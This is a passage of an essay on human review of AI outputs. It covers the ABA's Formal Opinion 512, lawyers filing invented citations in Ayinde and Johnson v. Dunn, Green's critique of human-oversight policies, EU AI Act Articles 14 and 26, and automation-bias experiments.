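In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, the American Bar Association's ethics committee wrote that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Less checking may be enough for a tool designed for legal work, or for a limited task such as generating ideas, especially if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives good reason to rely on it. The Mississippi Bar has adopted the same wording, but a writer in the National Law Review calls the guidance wrong.

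The critic has a point about citations. An invented case is useless to a judge even if it came from specialised software, and looking up a case may take only a minute. Generating ideas is different, because a lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments still has to research the ones they use. Past experience with a tool is a good reason to trust it only if the lawyer has checked the results. A lawyer who has used a tool for a year without opening the cases it cites is in the same position as the students in Jones and colleagues' study who never learned the right answers.

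The committee also considers a tool that summarises a large set of contracts. A lawyer who has checked its summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate need not necessarily read all the rest. This is a reasonable use of sampling, but even if 59 randomly chosen summaries are all accurate, about 5% of the full set could still be wrong. A client should not accept that risk when a takeover depends on one clause, though it may be acceptable for a rough overview.

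### Whether naming a reviewer only moves the blame

Critics argue that appointing a human reviewer gives an organisation someone to blame without making anyone more likely to catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable.

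The experiments on missed errors support much of this criticism. Reviewers may also have to answer for checks they had no time to make. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, notes that how far someone followed the instructions will matter if a system causes harm. But a recruiter who has an hour to review 200 verdicts gets 18 seconds for each, however good the instructions are.

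In Ayinde, an earlier judge wrongly placed part of the blame on a paralegal at the law centre. The High Court judges found that she had "acted appropriately throughout", but only after the client agreed to let them see confidential correspondence, as 11KBW describes.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a legal duty may also require the conditions that make checking possible. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override the system, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, although "support" could include it. Overriding also has to be easy. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers flagged fewer values when they had to type in a correction, so overseers may rarely override a system if they have to fill in a two-page form to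 do it.

Responsibility can also extend beyond the reviewer. The judges in Ayinde wanted the regulator to look at who had trained and supervised the barrister and given her work, according to Expert Witness, a directory of experts for court cases. They also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure their lawyers use AI properly. The SCHUFA judgment likewise prevents a credit agency from leaving all responsibility to the bank that receives its score.

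A reviewer with time and authority still can't check advice without the evidence behind it. A lawyer can look up a case, but a bank employee can't check how a credit score was calculated if the credit agency keeps the method secret. Green proposes that government agencies be required to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. This is a better test than asking whether someone signed the form, and it could apply outside government too.

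### Evidence that the rules change behaviour

Nobody can yet measure how Article 14 affects reviewers, because its main application date is December 2027. Lawyers' duties are much older, but lawyers have continued to file invented cases. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco wrote that if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite. However, a rising number of such cases wouldn't prove that the rules have no effect, because more lawyers now use AI and their opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. Courts also don't see the invented cases that lawyers catch before filing.

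Two experiments with flight simulators offer more direct evidence on accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues had found no significant effect from holding professional pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, although they may simply have been more careful.

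Neither experiment tested a legal duty or compared automated advice with a colleague's. Employers could plant errors in the advice their reviewers check, attributing some to colleagues and others to the system. They could run this test before December 2027 and again after Article 14 applies.
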